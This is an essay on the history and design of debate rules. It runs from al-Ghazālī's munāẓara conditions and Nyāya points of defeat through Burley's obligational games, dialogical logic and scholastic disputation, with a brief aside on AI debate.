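Someone who has lost an object does not mind whether he or his helper finds it, and he thanks the helper for showing him a better place to look. Al-Ghazālī's examples come from the Companions, the first generation of Muslims. When someone asked the governor Abū Mūsā about a man who had died fighting for God, Abū Mūsā said the man was in Paradise. Ibn Masʿūd objected that this was true only if the man had been sincere. Abū Mūsā agreed and told people to ask Ibn Masʿūd in future. Al-Ghazālī says that even the most insignificant jurist of his own day would have insisted there was no need to mention sincerity because everyone knew it was required.

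The seventh condition concerns debaters who say "I am under no obligation to bring this up." Al-Ghazālī replies that although the rules of dialectic impose no such obligation, a Muslim who knows something about religion has a duty to reveal it when another asks. He also describes a critic who says that he knows of other explanations but need not list them. The critic is either lying or hiding knowledge from someone who has asked for it. A plain denial of the kind that al-Samarqandī later allowed avoids the lie, because the questioner does not claim to know anything, but he can still hide what he knows.

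The same condition protects people who change their minds. Al-Ghazālī objects to rejecting an argument merely because it contradicts something the speaker said earlier, since returning to the truth refutes the error. But a debater who may contradict himself freely could escape every difficulty by changing his position. The ADAB project, which is designing a university debating format based on munāẓara, offers a sensible compromise. One of its possible fouls is abandoning an earlier commitment without acknowledging the change.

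Al-Ghazālī thought that debating for victory corrupted the debaters. He compares it to wine, which a man may choose as the least harmful of several sins, only to commit the others when he is drunk. He lists pride, conceit, jealousy, envy, self-justification and love of power among the vices such debating encourages. A debater who sometimes wins and sometimes loses will envy anyone people consider more learned. His pride leads him to quarrel over how near he sits to the centre of the hall, or who should go first down a narrow street.

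Al-Ghazālī blames patrons for much of this. Rulers first enjoyed debates about theology. When these threatened to cause bloodshed, the rulers turned to legal disputes between the schools of al-Shāfiʿī and Abū Ḥanīfa, and scholars neglected the disagreements of other jurists. He says that if the rulers had favoured another subject, the scholars would have taken that up and still claimed to be serving God. He wants to reform the colleagues he describes, so his account is poor evidence of how many behaved this way. But it explains how men who all claimed the same pious motive could end up debating whatever their patrons liked.

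Some of his conditions do not depend on good character. An organiser can hold the debate in private, choose a real case and match debaters of similar ability. These arrangements remove some of the rewards for showing off, even if the debaters still want those rewards. Al-Ghazālī says that a man may spend a long time alone with a colleague and refuse to discuss anything, then start an argument as soon as an audience arrives. However, outsiders cannot check what the debaters said in private or learn from it.

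### What an honest debater adds

The main argument for rules is that a judge can apply them without knowing anyone's motives. He can see whether the claimant has supported a premise, but any rival could claim to bear no ill will, as the Nyāya condition requires. Al-Ghazālī's contemporaries compared themselves to the Companions but, by his account, behaved quite differently. Designers who presume that one of the AI systems in a debate is honest face a similar difficulty.

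The ADAB project asked the logician Shahid Rahman whether treating argument as a game with winning strategies would leave out virtue. In *Preliminary White Paper Expert Consultation Series Questions for Prof. Rahman*, Rahman replies that asserting something in such a game means taking responsibility for it, so there is no room for an irresponsible quarreller. This is a good answer about what a debater says, but it does not deal with what he leaves out. The claimant in the dispute over the mule, for example, could know of a respected judge's ruling in favour of the borrower and still defend every premise he asserts without mentioning it.

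In contemporary philosophy, Daniel Cohen and Andrew Aberdein have developed virtue theories of argument, which assess arguers as well as their arguments. They value a willingness to listen, to question the obvious and to change one's position. Critics object that a dishonest person can offer a sound proof, and that his dishonesty is no reason to reject it. They are right about a proof that the judge can check himself. But when the judge has to rely on a debater to report contrary evidence, the debater's honesty affects how strongly his silence suggests that there is none.

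Suppose that a contrary ruling exists in half of all such cases and that the claimant always knows about it. An honest claimant always mentions it, and one who only wants to win never does. The questioner, if there is one, knows of the ruling half the time and mentions it whenever he does. If nobody mentions a ruling, the chance that one exists is as follows:

| What the judge knows about the claimant | No questioner | Questioner knows of the ruling half the time |
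|---|---|---|
| He only wants to win | 50% | 33% |
| He is equally likely to be honest or to want only to win | 33% | 20% |
| He is honest | 0% | 0% |

If the judge knows that the claimant is honest, adding a questioner doesn't change the risk of a hidden ruling. If the judge is unsure, adding one reduces that risk from 33% to 20%. To get the same reduction without a questioner, the judge would have to be 75% sure that the claimant was honest. It may be easier to find a questioner who knows half of what the claimant knows than to be that sure of the claimant's character.

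This does not mean every debate should be a contest. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, a philosopher who studies argumentation, holds that how adversarial an argument should be depends on how much the parties' interests already conflict. Two judges who want to decide a case correctly can follow al-Ghazālī's advice and tell each other everything they know. The mule's owner and the borrower cannot both keep the money, so each has a reason to hide things, and so rules and an opponent matter more. Oruç and colleagues suggest that even fierce opponents cooperate if each performs his role well. But this works only if they are fairly evenly matched, since a good attack may defeat a truth that is badly defended.

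Oruç and colleagues also argue that practice under the rules gradually makes people better arguers, because following the rules requires patience and other virtues. Al-Ghazālī and Plato both feared that practice in debate would have the opposite effect. Both views may be right, but about different debates. A student praised for helping his opponent repair an argument is likely to learn something different from one praised for silencing his opponent. None of these writers measures how strong either effect is.

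Rules and character prevent different failures, and neither prevents all of them:

| Failure | Can a judge catch it by applying the rules? | Would a sincere debater avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant won't support a disputed premise | Yes | Usually |
| The questioner takes over the claimant's job | Yes | Not always, since he may simply be eager |
| The proof contains an honest mistake | Only if the questioner finds it | No |
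| A debater leaves out contrary evidence | Only if someone else knows of it | Yes |
| A debater pretends to want the truth | No | Yes, but a judge may not be able to tell who is sincere |
| A debater seeks out weak opponents | No, but the organiser can choose the opponents | Yes |
| Both debaters accept a false premise | No | No |

The last failure is especially serious in munāẓara because a debate can end when the questioner reaches a premise he has to accept. In its questions to the historian Walter Edward Young, the ADAB team notes that munāẓara scholars assumed wide acceptance of the Quran, the Prophet's example and scholarly consensus as sources of knowledge. People who share these sources can settle many disputes, but they may share mistakes about what follows from them. In the dispute over the mule, both debaters accept that the careful neighbour would owe nothing. If they are wrong,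 the claimant did not need to change his proof, and he is unlikely to find out unless somebody who disagrees about the neighbour joins the debate.

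## Naming fouls and declaring a loser in Nyāya debate

The munāẓara theorists named a few faults, such as taking over the claimant's job. The *Nyāya-sūtra*, compiled many centuries earlier, lists far more: three quibbles, twenty-four futile rejoinders and twenty-two points of defeat. Shah concludes in *Indian Logic Part 01* that its main concern was public debate. The lists support this conclusion, since some of the faults, such as leaving the debate before it ends, have nothing to do with logic.

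### Three quibbles

A quibble (*chala*) opposes a statement by giving it a meaning the speaker did not intend (1.2.10–17). A verbal quibble exploits an ambiguous word. The Sanskrit word *nava* means both "new" and "nine", so the Sanskrit for "the boy has a new blanket" can also mean "the boy has nine blankets". The critic takes the second meaning and objects that the boy has only one.

A generalising quibble treats a remark as more general than the speaker meant it to be. Suppose someone praises a Brahmin for his learning and character, and a second man replies that these qualities are natural in a Brahmin. A critic objects that a Brahmin who has neglected his rites must then have these qualities too. But the second man was praising this Brahmin, not stating a rule about all Brahmins. Similarly, someone may praise a fertile field by saying that nobody even needs to sow it.

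A figurative quibble takes a figure of speech literally. When someone says that the platforms are shouting, the critic denies it, because only the people on them are shouting.

Vātsyāyana's reply to the verbal quibble gives a judge a test. A critic who prefers an odd reading must point to something in the circumstances that favours it. Most words are general, and the situation shows what the speaker means by them, so someone told to take the goat to the village doesn't try to take every goat. The boy obviously has one blanket, so nothing favours "nine". When both readings are reasonable, the judge can ask the speaker which he meant.

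### Futile rejoinders

A futile rejoinder (*jāti*) is an objection based on mere likeness or unlikeness (1.2.18). Vātsyāyana illustrates many of the twenty-four kinds with arguments about sound. Nyāya disagreed on this subject with the Mīmāṃsā school, which held that the words of the Vedas are eternal. In the usual example, the proponent argues that sound is impermanent because effort produces it, as a potter's effort produces a pot.

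One rejoinder (5.1.32–34) is that if sound is impermanent because it is like a pot, then everything is impermanent, since everything is like a pot in that it exists. This ignores the reason given for the original claim, which is that sound, like a pot, is produced. Being produced is a good reason if whatever is produced perishes, but existing is not a good reason, at least for a Nyāya debater, who believes that some things exist forever. Vātsyāyana also answers, more briefly, that if any likeness were enough to defeat a claim, the objection would defeat itself, because it resembles the argument it attacks in having a thesis, a reason and the other steps.

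Another rejoinder (5.1.37–38) is harder to dismiss. The opponent points out that effort can reveal a thing instead of producing it, as digging reveals water, so a speaker may only reveal a sound that already existed. The proponent should answer that a hidden thing has something hiding it, as the ground hides the water, and that nobody has found anything that hides a sound before someone utters it.

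The objection needs a real answer, so "futile" is a poor name for it. Prets (2001), in *Futile and false rejoinders*, argues that the early rejoinders were genuine challenges that forced debaters to justify the connection between their reasons and their conclusions. Prets also notes that the Buddhist manual *Upāyahṛdaya* accepts twenty of them as valid refutations.

The *Nyāya-sūtra* also describes what happens when the proponent answers badly (5.1.39–43). If he says only that the objection is also inconclusive, the opponent says the same about this reply. The proponent then accuses the opponent of admitting the fault in his own objection, and the opponent replies that the proponent had already admitted the same fault in his own argument. After six steps, neither has proved anything. Vātsyāyana says that the proponent would have established his thesis if he had asked at the third step what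 was hiding the sound.

Prets finds a similar exchange about whether the self is eternal in the *Upāyahṛdaya*, a Buddhist manual, but there the critic wins. That result favours the side attacking a doctrine Buddhists reject.

### Twenty-two ways to lose

A point of defeat (*nigrahasthāna*) is a fault by which a debater shows that he has misunderstood something or failed to understand it (1.2.19). Jha, in *Gautama's Nyayasutras*, translates the term as "clincher", because one is enough to end the debate. The manual lists them in 5.2. They can be grouped by what they prevent:

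| What the rules prevent | Points of defeat |
|---|---|
| Changing the thesis or its support | Giving up one's own example; switching to another thesis; disowning the thesis; changing the reason; departing from one's own doctrine |
| Evasion | Failing to restate the opponent's point; failing to understand it; having no answer; leaving on a pretext; replying only that the opponent has the same fault |
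| Irrelevance | Talking about something else |
| Obscurity | Meaningless sounds; unintelligible statements; disconnected words; steps in the wrong order |
| Repetition and padding | Saying the same thing again; adding unnecessary reasons or examples |
| Fallacy | A reason that contradicts the thesis; a missing step; a fallacious reason |
| Bad refereeing by the debaters | Missing an opponent's fault; alleging one that is not there |

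Vātsyāyana explains several of the faults in the first row with a weaker argument that sound is impermanent because the senses perceive it, as they perceive a pot. The opponent replies that the senses also perceive universals, such as the property that all pots share, and that universals are eternal. The proponent then loses the debate if he gives any of three answers. If he says that the pot may be eternal too, he gives up his own example. If he says that sound, unlike a universal, is not present everywhere, he switches to another thesis. If he asks who ever said that sound was impermanent, he disowns his thesis.

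A debater also loses if he adds a qualification to his reason after the opponent has attacked it (5.2.6). By this rule, the claimant in the dispute over the mule would have lost as soon as he limited his premise to people who hold property for their own benefit, even though the change improved his proof. *Indian Logic Part 03* calls such a change a confession that the original reason was bad. That is accurate, but debaters who want the truth should be able to admit that a reason was bad and try again.

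### Three repetitions

When a debater does not follow an argument, he may be slow or the speaker may be obscure. Under the manual's rules, the audience's understanding determines who is at fault. If a speaker has stated his point three times and neither the audience nor the opponent understands it, the speaker loses (5.2.9). Vātsyāyana has in mind people who hide a weak argument behind double meanings, rare words or rapid speech. If the audience understands but the opponent cannot restate the point after hearing it three times, the opponent loses (5.2.16), because he cannot refute a point he cannot state. He also loses if he does not understand it (5.2.17).

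| After three statements | Opponent understands and can restate the point | Opponent does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Audience understands | Debate continues | Opponent loses |
| Audience does not understand | Debate continues | Speaker loses |

This rule therefore keeps an opponent from winning by pretending not to understand what everyone else has understood, and a speaker from winning by confusing everyone. The physician who strings together tangled quotations before an ignorant assembly would lose under it, provided that his listeners admitted they didn't understand him.

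The rule is less fair to an honest speaker with a difficult argument and an ignorant audience. A speaker with an excellent argument can also commit a related fault, meaningless sounds. Vācaspati's example is a southerner who argues in his own Dravidian language with a northerner who does not know it.

### The price of calling a foul

If one debater incurs a point of defeat and the other fails to charge him with it, the second debater loses (5.2.21). The first would reveal his own fault by pointing out the omission, so Vātsyāyana has the assembly do it when someone asks, "Who is defeated?" A debater also loses if he charges his opponent with a fault the opponent has not committed (5.2.22). Vācaspati includes all the futile rejoinders under this rule, which may explain why they are not listed separately among the points of defeat.

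Together, the two rules penalize both false charges and missed faults. Suppose a debater suspects a fault but isn't sure, he has an even chance of winning if the debate continues, and the assembly always knows whether there was a fault. If false charges carried no penalty, he should make one however slight his suspicion. If only false charges lose the debate, he should speak only when the probability of a fault is above a half. If missing a fault also loses the debate, he should speak when the probability is above a third. At one third, a charge wins one time in three. Silence wins equally often, because there is no fault two times in three, and he wins half of those debates.

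| Chance of winning if the debate continues | How sure he must be if only false charges lose | How sure he must be if missed faults lose too |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | More than 50% | More than 33% |
| 80% | More than 80% | More than 44% |

The rule on missed faults matters most for a debater who is ahead. Without it, he would let a probable fault pass to protect his lead, and the assembly might never hear about it. But if the assembly would not notice the fault either, he can again stay silent safely, and the figures return to 50% and 80%.

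### Who may charge what, and who decides

In vāda, debaters may charge only some of these points of defeat. Vātsyāyana's examples are a reason that contradicts the speaker's own doctrine, a missing step, and an unnecessary reason or example. Changing one's reason is not among them. Jha reports that a later commentator, Udayana, sorted the whole list into four groups. Six points of defeat cannot arise in vāda, and seven can arise but should not be charged. Debaters may charge another seven. The remaining two, a fallacious reason and a false accusation, end the debate.

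An assembly decides the outcome of a debate for victory. In a passage translated by Sasaki, Bhāsarvajña says that such a debate has four parts. Indian writers usually take these to be the two debaters, the assessors and a president. The assessors should be neutral, and Nyāya writers also call a neutral umpire *madhyastha*, "one who stands in the middle". According to Vādideva Sūri, a twelfth-century Jain, the assessors settle who will speak first, note the strengths and faults of each side's arguments, stop the debate at the right time and announce the result. He says the president listens to them and to the debaters, and prevents quarrels.

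The rules made most sense in debates held before such an assembly. *Indian Logic Part 03* argues that the futile rejoinders and points of defeat lost their practical importance once serious debate moved into written texts. A reader can reread an obscure sentence, and an author cannot walk out halfway through the debate.

### Shorter lists and stricter victories

Dharmakīrti reduced the twenty-two points of defeat to two, one for each side. The proponent is at fault if he leaves out part of his proof or says something that contributes nothing to it. The opponent is at fault if he fails to point out a real fault or alleges a false one. *Indian Logic* reports that Dharmakīrti thought a theory of fallacies made a separate theory of defeat unnecessary. Jayanta replied that the twenty-two were only illustrations, and that Dharmakīrti's two faults, properly interpreted, repeated the two in the Nyāya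 definition, misunderstanding and failing to understand. This reply defends the definition better than the list, because if the list is only illustrative, a debater cannot know in advance everything that could make him lose.

Dharmakīrti also objected to the rule against disowning one's thesis, arguing that a debater who does so has already lost because his reason was inconclusive. Vācaspati answered that the debater has not lost until the opponent makes that charge, and that he disowns his thesis before then. Vācaspati is right that a judge needs such a rule, because otherwise a debater could escape each charge by disowning his thesis before the opponent made it.

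Under Dharmakīrti's scheme, a debater can commit a fault without losing. Suppose the proponent gives a correct proof, the opponent alleges a fault that is not there, and the proponent does not answer. Under the *Nyāya-sūtra*, the false charge is a point of defeat, so the proponent loses for failing to point it out. Sasaki explains that for Dharmakīrti neither side wins, because the proponent has not corrected the opponent's mistake and so has not explained the truth.

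Jain philosophers wanted the winner to prove his own thesis. Hemacandra's twelfth-century *Pramāṇamīmāṃsā* defines victory this way, so finding a fault in the other side's argument is not enough. This rule suits a judge who has to act on the winner's claim. But under it, an engineer who shows only that the doctor's evidence against the well is weak could not win, even if he is right about the evidence.

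Madhva, a thirteenth-century Vedānta philosopher, kept six grounds of defeat. Sudo lists them as contradiction, irrelevance, omission, excess, agreement and failure to speak.

### Whether the loser was wrong

Vātsyāyana accepts that someone who holds a true doctrine can incur a point of defeat (on 5.2.1). A debater who breaks off the debate because he has work to do, or who repeats himself, may still have been right. If a debater loses because he missed his opponent's fault, the opponent wins despite having committed it.

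Even the logical faults do not show that the loser's thesis is false. In Vātsyāyana's example of a reason that contradicts the thesis, a debater says that a substance is different from its qualities, because we never perceive anything except colours and other qualities (5.2.4). At least one of these statements must be wrong, but it could be the reason rather than the thesis. A fallacious reason is even weaker evidence against the thesis. The proponent who says that sound is impermanent because the senses perceive it loses, since he has no good answer to the example of universals. Nyāya philosophers still believed that sound is impermanent, but argued for this on the ground that sound is produced by effort.

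## Writing the rules as a formal game

The assembly at a Nyāya debate had to judge, for example, whether a speaker had made himself clear. From the thirteenth century, logicians in Latin Europe wrote rules for a game that left much less to judgement. In an *obligational game*, the questioner gives the answerer a sentence to assume, usually an obviously false one, and the answerer responds to further sentences while upholding it. He doesn't have to weigh how plausible each premise is, as the answerer did in Aristotle's game, but only to know the relevant facts and see what follows from what. A judge who can do the same can check every response.

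### Burley's rules

Walter Burley set out what became the standard rules in *Obligations*, written at Oxford in about 1302. He described six kinds of game. In the most common, the questioner proposes a sentence, and the answerer accepts it as an assumption if it could be true. The questioner then offers other sentences one at a time, and the answerer grants, denies or doubts each one, where doubting only means saying that he does not know. The questioner tries to make him grant something impossible that the assumed sentence does not commit him to. When the questioner calls "time's up", the players can review how well the answerer did.

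The answerer should respond as follows:

1. Grant the assumed sentence whenever the questioner offers it.
2. Grant whatever follows from the assumed sentence and your earlier answers.
3. Deny whatever conflicts with them.
4. Answer everything else by the facts: grant what you know to be true, deny what you know to be false, and doubt the rest.

Denying a sentence counts as accepting its opposite, while doubting one adds nothing. Burley calls a sentence "relevant" if the second or third rule applies to it, and "irrelevant" otherwise.

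Suppose you are in Paris, you are not a bishop, and you must assume that you are in Rome. The questioner offers two sentences:

| Sentence | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Grant | It is irrelevant, and it is true because you are in Paris |
| You are a bishop | Grant | It follows, because you have assumed that you are in Rome |

Now suppose he offers the same sentences in the opposite order:

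| Sentence | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| You are a bishop | Deny | It is irrelevant and false |
| You are not in Rome or you are a bishop | Deny | You have assumed that you are in Rome and denied that you are a bishop |

The questioner can therefore make you grant or deny that you are a bishop just by changing the order. Burley knew this, and held that a questioner who starts from a false sentence can prove any other falsehood compatible with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, this did not trouble him, because the game was about logical relations between sentences, not their truth. But your answers would be poor evidence about you, because they depend mostly on the questioner's tactics.

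The answerer may have to respond differently to the same sentence within one game. In an example from Burley, you assume that either the king is sitting or you are running. In fact you are not running, and you don't know what the king is doing. When the questioner first offers "the king is sitting", you doubt it. He then offers "you are running", and you deny it. If he offers "the king is sitting" again, you must now grant it, although you have learned nothing about the king.

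In return, the answerer is guaranteed to stay consistent however long the game lasts. *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles* (Read, 2013) explains why. The assumed sentence could be true, so the list of accepted sentences starts out consistent. If the next sentence follows from the list, adding it cannot create a contradiction. If it conflicts with the list, its negation follows, and the answerer can add that instead. If it does neither, the list is compatible with both the sentence and its negation, so he can answer according to the facts.

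The guarantee holds only if the answerer notices what follows, which can require knowledge beyond logic. Suppose you accept the assumption "you are running or you are a donkey". "You are running" looks irrelevant and false, so you deny it, and then you have to grant that you are a donkey. Burley replies that you should have granted that you were running, because a person cannot be a donkey. If you instead assume that you are a bishop or a priest, you must grant that you are a priest, because every bishop is one. An answerer who did not know this about bishops could break the rules without making a logical mistake.

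### Two ways to stop the order from mattering

Roger Swyneshed, who wrote on the game in the early 1330s, tested relevance only against the assumed sentence, not against earlier answers. In the game about Rome, "you are not in Rome or you are a bishop" is still irrelevant and true, so you grant it. "You are a bishop" does not follow from being in Rome, so it is irrelevant too, and you deny it because it is false. You have now accepted three claims that cannot all be true: that you are in Rome, that you are either not in Rome or a bishop, and that you are not a bishop.

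Swyneshed accepted this result. He held that you may grant an "or" sentence and deny both its parts, or grant two sentences and deny the "and" sentence that joins them. But his rule has advantages. The questioner can no longer prove that you are a bishop. You do not have to remember what you have said, and you give the same response whenever a sentence comes up, unless the facts change.

Read defends Swyneshed by arguing that granting a sentence in this game is not the same as calling it true. He cites a comparison with book-keeping made by the historian of logic Mikko Yrjönsuuri. Following that comparison, a judge could keep two accounts, one for answers that depend on the assumed sentence and one for answers that depend on the facts. "You are in Rome" goes in the first, and the other two answers go in the second. Each account is consistent, and the contradiction appears only when someone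 combines them.

In the 1320s, Richard Kilvington wanted the answerer to respond as he would if the assumed sentence were true. If you were in Rome, you would still not be a bishop, so by his rule you should deny both sentences, whichever comes first.

| Whose rule | "Not in Rome or a bishop", then "a bishop" | "A bishop", then "not in Rome or a bishop" | Are all the answers consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
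| Burley's | Grant, grant | Deny, deny | Yes |
| Swyneshed's | Grant, deny | Deny, grant | No |
| Kilvington's | Deny, deny | Deny, deny | Yes |

Kilvington's rule looks best in this table, but it is the hardest to apply. Two people who know the same facts and the same logic could disagree about whether, if you were in Rome, you would have travelled there by sea, and a judge could not settle the matter by checking what follows from what. So his rule requires the kind of judgement that exact rules were supposed to replace. Most later writers kept Burley's rules, although Swyneshed also had followers.

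### What the exercise was for

No record of an actual obligational game survives, and scholars disagree about why anybody would have played one. Paul Spade, following a suggestion by Norman Kretzmann, proposed that it was a form of counterfactual reasoning, which works out what would happen if something false were true. Eleonore Stump and Christopher Martin resisted this. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* (2003) sets out one objection, that Burley's questioner can prove anything compatible with the assumed sentence. If the assumed sentence is that you are in Rome, for example, the questioner can prove that you are a bishop, but nobody thinks that you would be a bishop if you were in Rome.

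Stump thinks the games were tools for solving logical puzzles, and Yrjönsuuri treats them as a theory of thought experiments. Dutilh Novaes, in *Roger Swyneshed's obligationes*, describes Burley's version as a game of keeping answers consistent, and asks whether Swyneshed's was a game of recognising inferences. These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because the players did not all follow the same rules. Spade's proposal fits Kilvington's version well, and Dutilh Novaes assigns different aims to Burley's and Swyneshed's versions.

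Read thinks the games were exercises for students. His best evidence is an anonymous treatise of the 1330s, *De arte obligatoria*, whose author explains that the art trains an answerer to pay attention to what he has granted and denied, and adds that a liar needs a good memory for the same reason. This is stronger evidence than a modern scholar's sense of what the rules resemble. But the explanation fits Burley's game better than Swyneshed's, in which the answerer doesn't need to remember his earlier answers. It also fits the treatise itself rather badly, since its author agreed with Kilvington that the order of the sentences should not matter.

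### A game with a commitment store

The philosopher Charles Hamblin revived the idea of exact rules for argument in his book *Fallacies* (1970). Uckelman (2012) reports in *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* that obligational games were one of Hamblin's inspirations. Hamblin proposed studying dialogue by setting up "simple systems of precise but not necessarily realistic rules". A central part of these systems is the *commitment store*, a list of the statements that a player has accepted and can be held to. These may differ from what the player believes. In an obligational game, only the answerer has commitments, and he never makes claims of his own. In most modern systems, players also commit themselves by making claims.

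In a simple game of this kind, the doctor defends her thesis about the village well against the engineer. Whatever she claims or agrees to goes into her store. If he asks why she accepts a statement, she must give a reason or withdraw the statement. If her statements conflict, he may ask her to withdraw one. She loses if she withdraws her thesis, and wins if she still holds it after five questions.

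She begins by claiming that the well made all the sick people ill.

| Engineer's question | Doctor's answer | Change to her store |
|---|---|---|
| Why do you say that? | All the sick people drank from the well | She adds this statement |
| Did the miller's sons fall ill? | Yes | She adds that they did |
| Do they drink only spring water? | Yes | She adds that they do, and her store is now inconsistent |
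| Those answers conflict. Which do you withdraw? | That they drink only spring water | She removes this statement |
| Why do you think they drank from the well? | They drank there on market day | She adds this statement |

The doctor has answered five questions without withdrawing her thesis, so she wins.

Under Burley's rules, she would have had to answer the third question differently. She had already accepted that all the sick people drank from the well and that the sons fell ill. "They drink only spring water" conflicts with those answers, so she would have had to deny it even if she believed it. Her answers would have stayed consistent, and the engineer would have had less reason to ask about market day. Burley's rules help an answerer avoid contradictions, but someone who wants to know about the well needs to see where her beliefs contradict each other.

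The computer scientist McBurney and colleagues claim that players must be able to withdraw earlier commitments, because otherwise there would be no point in talking. Uckelman disagrees, since obligational games are worthwhile even though the answerer never withdraws anything. She is right about these games, which are exercises in consistency. But if the doctor could not take back a mistaken answer, she would have to choose between defending it and losing the debate even though her thesis might be true.

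### Winning once and always being able to win

The German philosophers Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz used debates to define logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) describes their games, in which a proponent defends a thesis against an opponent. The form of a statement determines how the other player may challenge it and how the speaker may defend it.

| Statement | Challenge | Defence |
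|---|---|---|
| A and B | Ask for whichever part you choose | State that part |
| A or B | Ask for one of the parts | State whichever part you choose |
| If A, then B | State A | State B |
| Not A | State A | None |

The proponent may state a simple sentence (one without "and", "or", "if" or "not") only after the opponent has stated it. A player with no move left loses.

Suppose the thesis is "if the well is dirty and the spring is clean, then the well is dirty". The opponent challenges it by stating "the well is dirty and the spring is clean". The proponent asks for the first part, and the opponent has to state "the well is dirty". The proponent can now repeat this sentence to complete his defence, so he wins. He has used only what his opponent said, and neither of them has checked whether the well is dirty.

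The proponent may win a single game only because the opponent played badly. Take the thesis "the well is dirty, and if the well is dirty, then it is dirty". If the opponent asks for the second part, the proponent can defend it and win. If she asks for the first part, he loses at once, because she has not said that the well is dirty. Lorenzen and Lorenz therefore call a thesis valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy, a plan that wins whatever the opponent does. The judge of a real debate usually sees only one game and has to guess whether a better opponent would have won.

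A seemingly minor procedural rule can decide both who wins and which logic the game follows. Suppose the thesis is "the well is dirty or the well is not dirty". The opponent asks the proponent to state one of the two parts. The proponent cannot yet state the first, so he states that the well is not dirty. The opponent challenges this by stating that it is dirty. In the original version of the game, a player may answer only the most recent unanswered challenge, so the proponent has no move and loses. In another version, he may answer the first challenge again. He now states that the well is dirty, which his opponent has just said, and wins. The original version matches intuitionistic logic, in which not every statement of the form "A or not A" is valid, and the other matches classical logic, in which every such statement is.

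Critics object that these games are too formal to count as real dialogues. In the standard version, nobody can ask for evidence for a simple statement such as "the well is dirty". Later versions let the opponent ask for the proponent's grounds for such a statement. This makes the game more like a debate, but the players then need a way to tell good grounds from bad ones.

### Matching the rules to the conversation

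The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue in 1995. All six could take place in the village with the well:

| Type | What the speakers are trying to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Resolve a difference of opinion | The doctor tries to convince the engineer that the well is to blame |
| Inquiry | Establish whether something is true | They go through the evidence together |
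| Information seeking | Learn what somebody else knows | The engineer asks which households fell ill |
| Deliberation | Decide what to do | The villagers discuss whether to close the well |
| Negotiation | Make a deal | Two households bargain over who will carry water from the spring |
| Eristic | Attack an opponent | The doctor and the engineer trade insults |

A move may be fair in one type of dialogue and unfair in another. A household bargaining over water need not reveal the most it would pay, but an engineer who keeps quiet about market day spoils an inquiry. He would not clearly belong in the last row, though, because Walton and Krabbe's eristic dialogue is a quarrel and he could be polite. Plato's idea of arguing for victory is broader. A debater who pretends to inquire while playing to win is harder to classify, since the types depend partly on what the speakers want.

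Uckelman argues that obligational games do not fit any of the six types. Both players know that the assumed sentence is false, neither is trying to persuade the other, and they are not fighting. She proposes a further type, for checking whether someone can maintain a set of statements consistently.

Pragma-dialectics, the theory that Keating compared with Nyāya, has ten rules for ordinary arguments. Neither side may prevent the other from making a claim or doubting one. Whoever makes a claim must defend it on request, and an attack on it must concern what that person said. Euthydemus broke the rule about attacks whenever he dropped one of Socrates' qualifications. Nobody may treat a premise as agreed when it is not, or deny a premise that has been agreed. A claimant must withdraw a claim if its defence fails, and a doubter must withdraw the doubt if the defence succeeds. Other rules require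 clear language, valid reasoning and suitable kinds of argument.

These rules cover much more of real argument than Burley's do, but are less exact. Two honest judges can disagree about whether an analogy was suitable or a sentence was clear, whereas under Burley's rules they should agree about whether you must grant that you are a bishop.

### What exact rules can guarantee

In the game with the commitment store, the doctor won by saying that the miller's sons drank at the well on market day. Even if she made this up, she broke no rule. She resolved the contradiction in her answers, gave a reason whenever the engineer asked for one, and finished within five questions. The rules do not require her reasons to be true, and no move lets the players go to the mill to check them.

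Consistency rules out few errors. If ten yes-or-no questions are logically independent, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer them. All of these sets of answers are consistent, but only one is completely true.

Rules about the burden of proof can ensure that the right person has to give a reason, but not that the reason is good. The doctor's first reason was that all the sick people drank from the well. If all the healthy people drank from it too, this is poor evidence. The engineer could have asked whether they did, but the rules didn't require him to.

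Designers can also make sure that a game ends. Burley's game lets the questioner repeat the same sentence indefinitely, so it ends only when somebody calls time. Lorenzen and Lorenz's games always end, because each player can repeat a challenge only a limited number of times. The doctor's game ends after five questions, but that limit may also have decided the result, since a sixth question could have exposed her invention.

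Uckelman checks Burley's game against thirteen requirements that McBurney and colleagues drew up for dialogues between computer agents, and finds that it meets all but four. The thirteen include clear rules, a stated purpose, fairness and simplicity, but none requires the winning claim to be true.

Burley's fourth rule does bring in the facts, and it works in the game about Rome because both players know that you are in Paris. In a dispute about the well, the players disagree about the facts. Each can apply the rule only according to their own beliefs, so somebody else may have to decide which premises are true, as the master did in a scholastic disputation.

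## Having a master settle the question in scholastic disputation

In a scholastic disputation, a university master settled the question after others had argued for and against an answer. He gave his own answer, his reasons for it, and a reply to each objection. Historians call this settlement the *determination*.

### From conflicting texts to a separate event

Medieval masters taught mainly by reading through an authoritative book and explaining it passage by passage, stopping where a sentence was obscure or two authorities disagreed. In the early twelfth century, Peter Abelard collected such disagreements in *Sic et Non* ("Yes and No"), which sets quotations from the Church Fathers against each other on more than 150 questions. His preface explains how a reader might reconcile the quotations, for example by checking whether two authors use a word in the same sense, but he leaves the questions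 open.

According to the Dominican historian Chenu (1963), masters later began to raise questions even about points everybody accepted, such as whether God exists. They did this to understand the answer better, not because they doubted it. By then they could study Aristotle's *Topics* and *Sophistical Refutations*, which Latin scholars recovered in the mid-twelfth century. Novikoff (2013), in *The Medieval Culture of Disputation*, thinks disputation might have developed quite differently without these books. At Paris, disputation gradually became an event separate from the lecture, and the university's earliest surviving statutes, from 1215, regulate its days and times.

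### Two sessions

In the Paris theology faculty of the thirteenth century, an ordinary disputation went roughly like this, by Chenu's account:

1. The master chose a question and announced it in the other schools, along with the date.
2. On the day, the other masters cancelled their morning lectures. Those who came raised objections first, followed by the bachelors (advanced students) and sometimes the other students.
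3. One of the master's own bachelors, the *respondent*, answered the objections, and the master helped him if necessary.
4. On his next teaching day, the master went over the material again in his own school. He put the objections in order, added some arguments for his own position, explained his solution and replied to the objections against it.

Williams (2005), in *Aquinas and the ethics of virtue*, adds that the master stated his thesis at the beginning and the respondent might have to defend it all morning against arguments people had prepared. Only a master had the authority to settle a question. Novikoff notes that the master sometimes did so on the same day.

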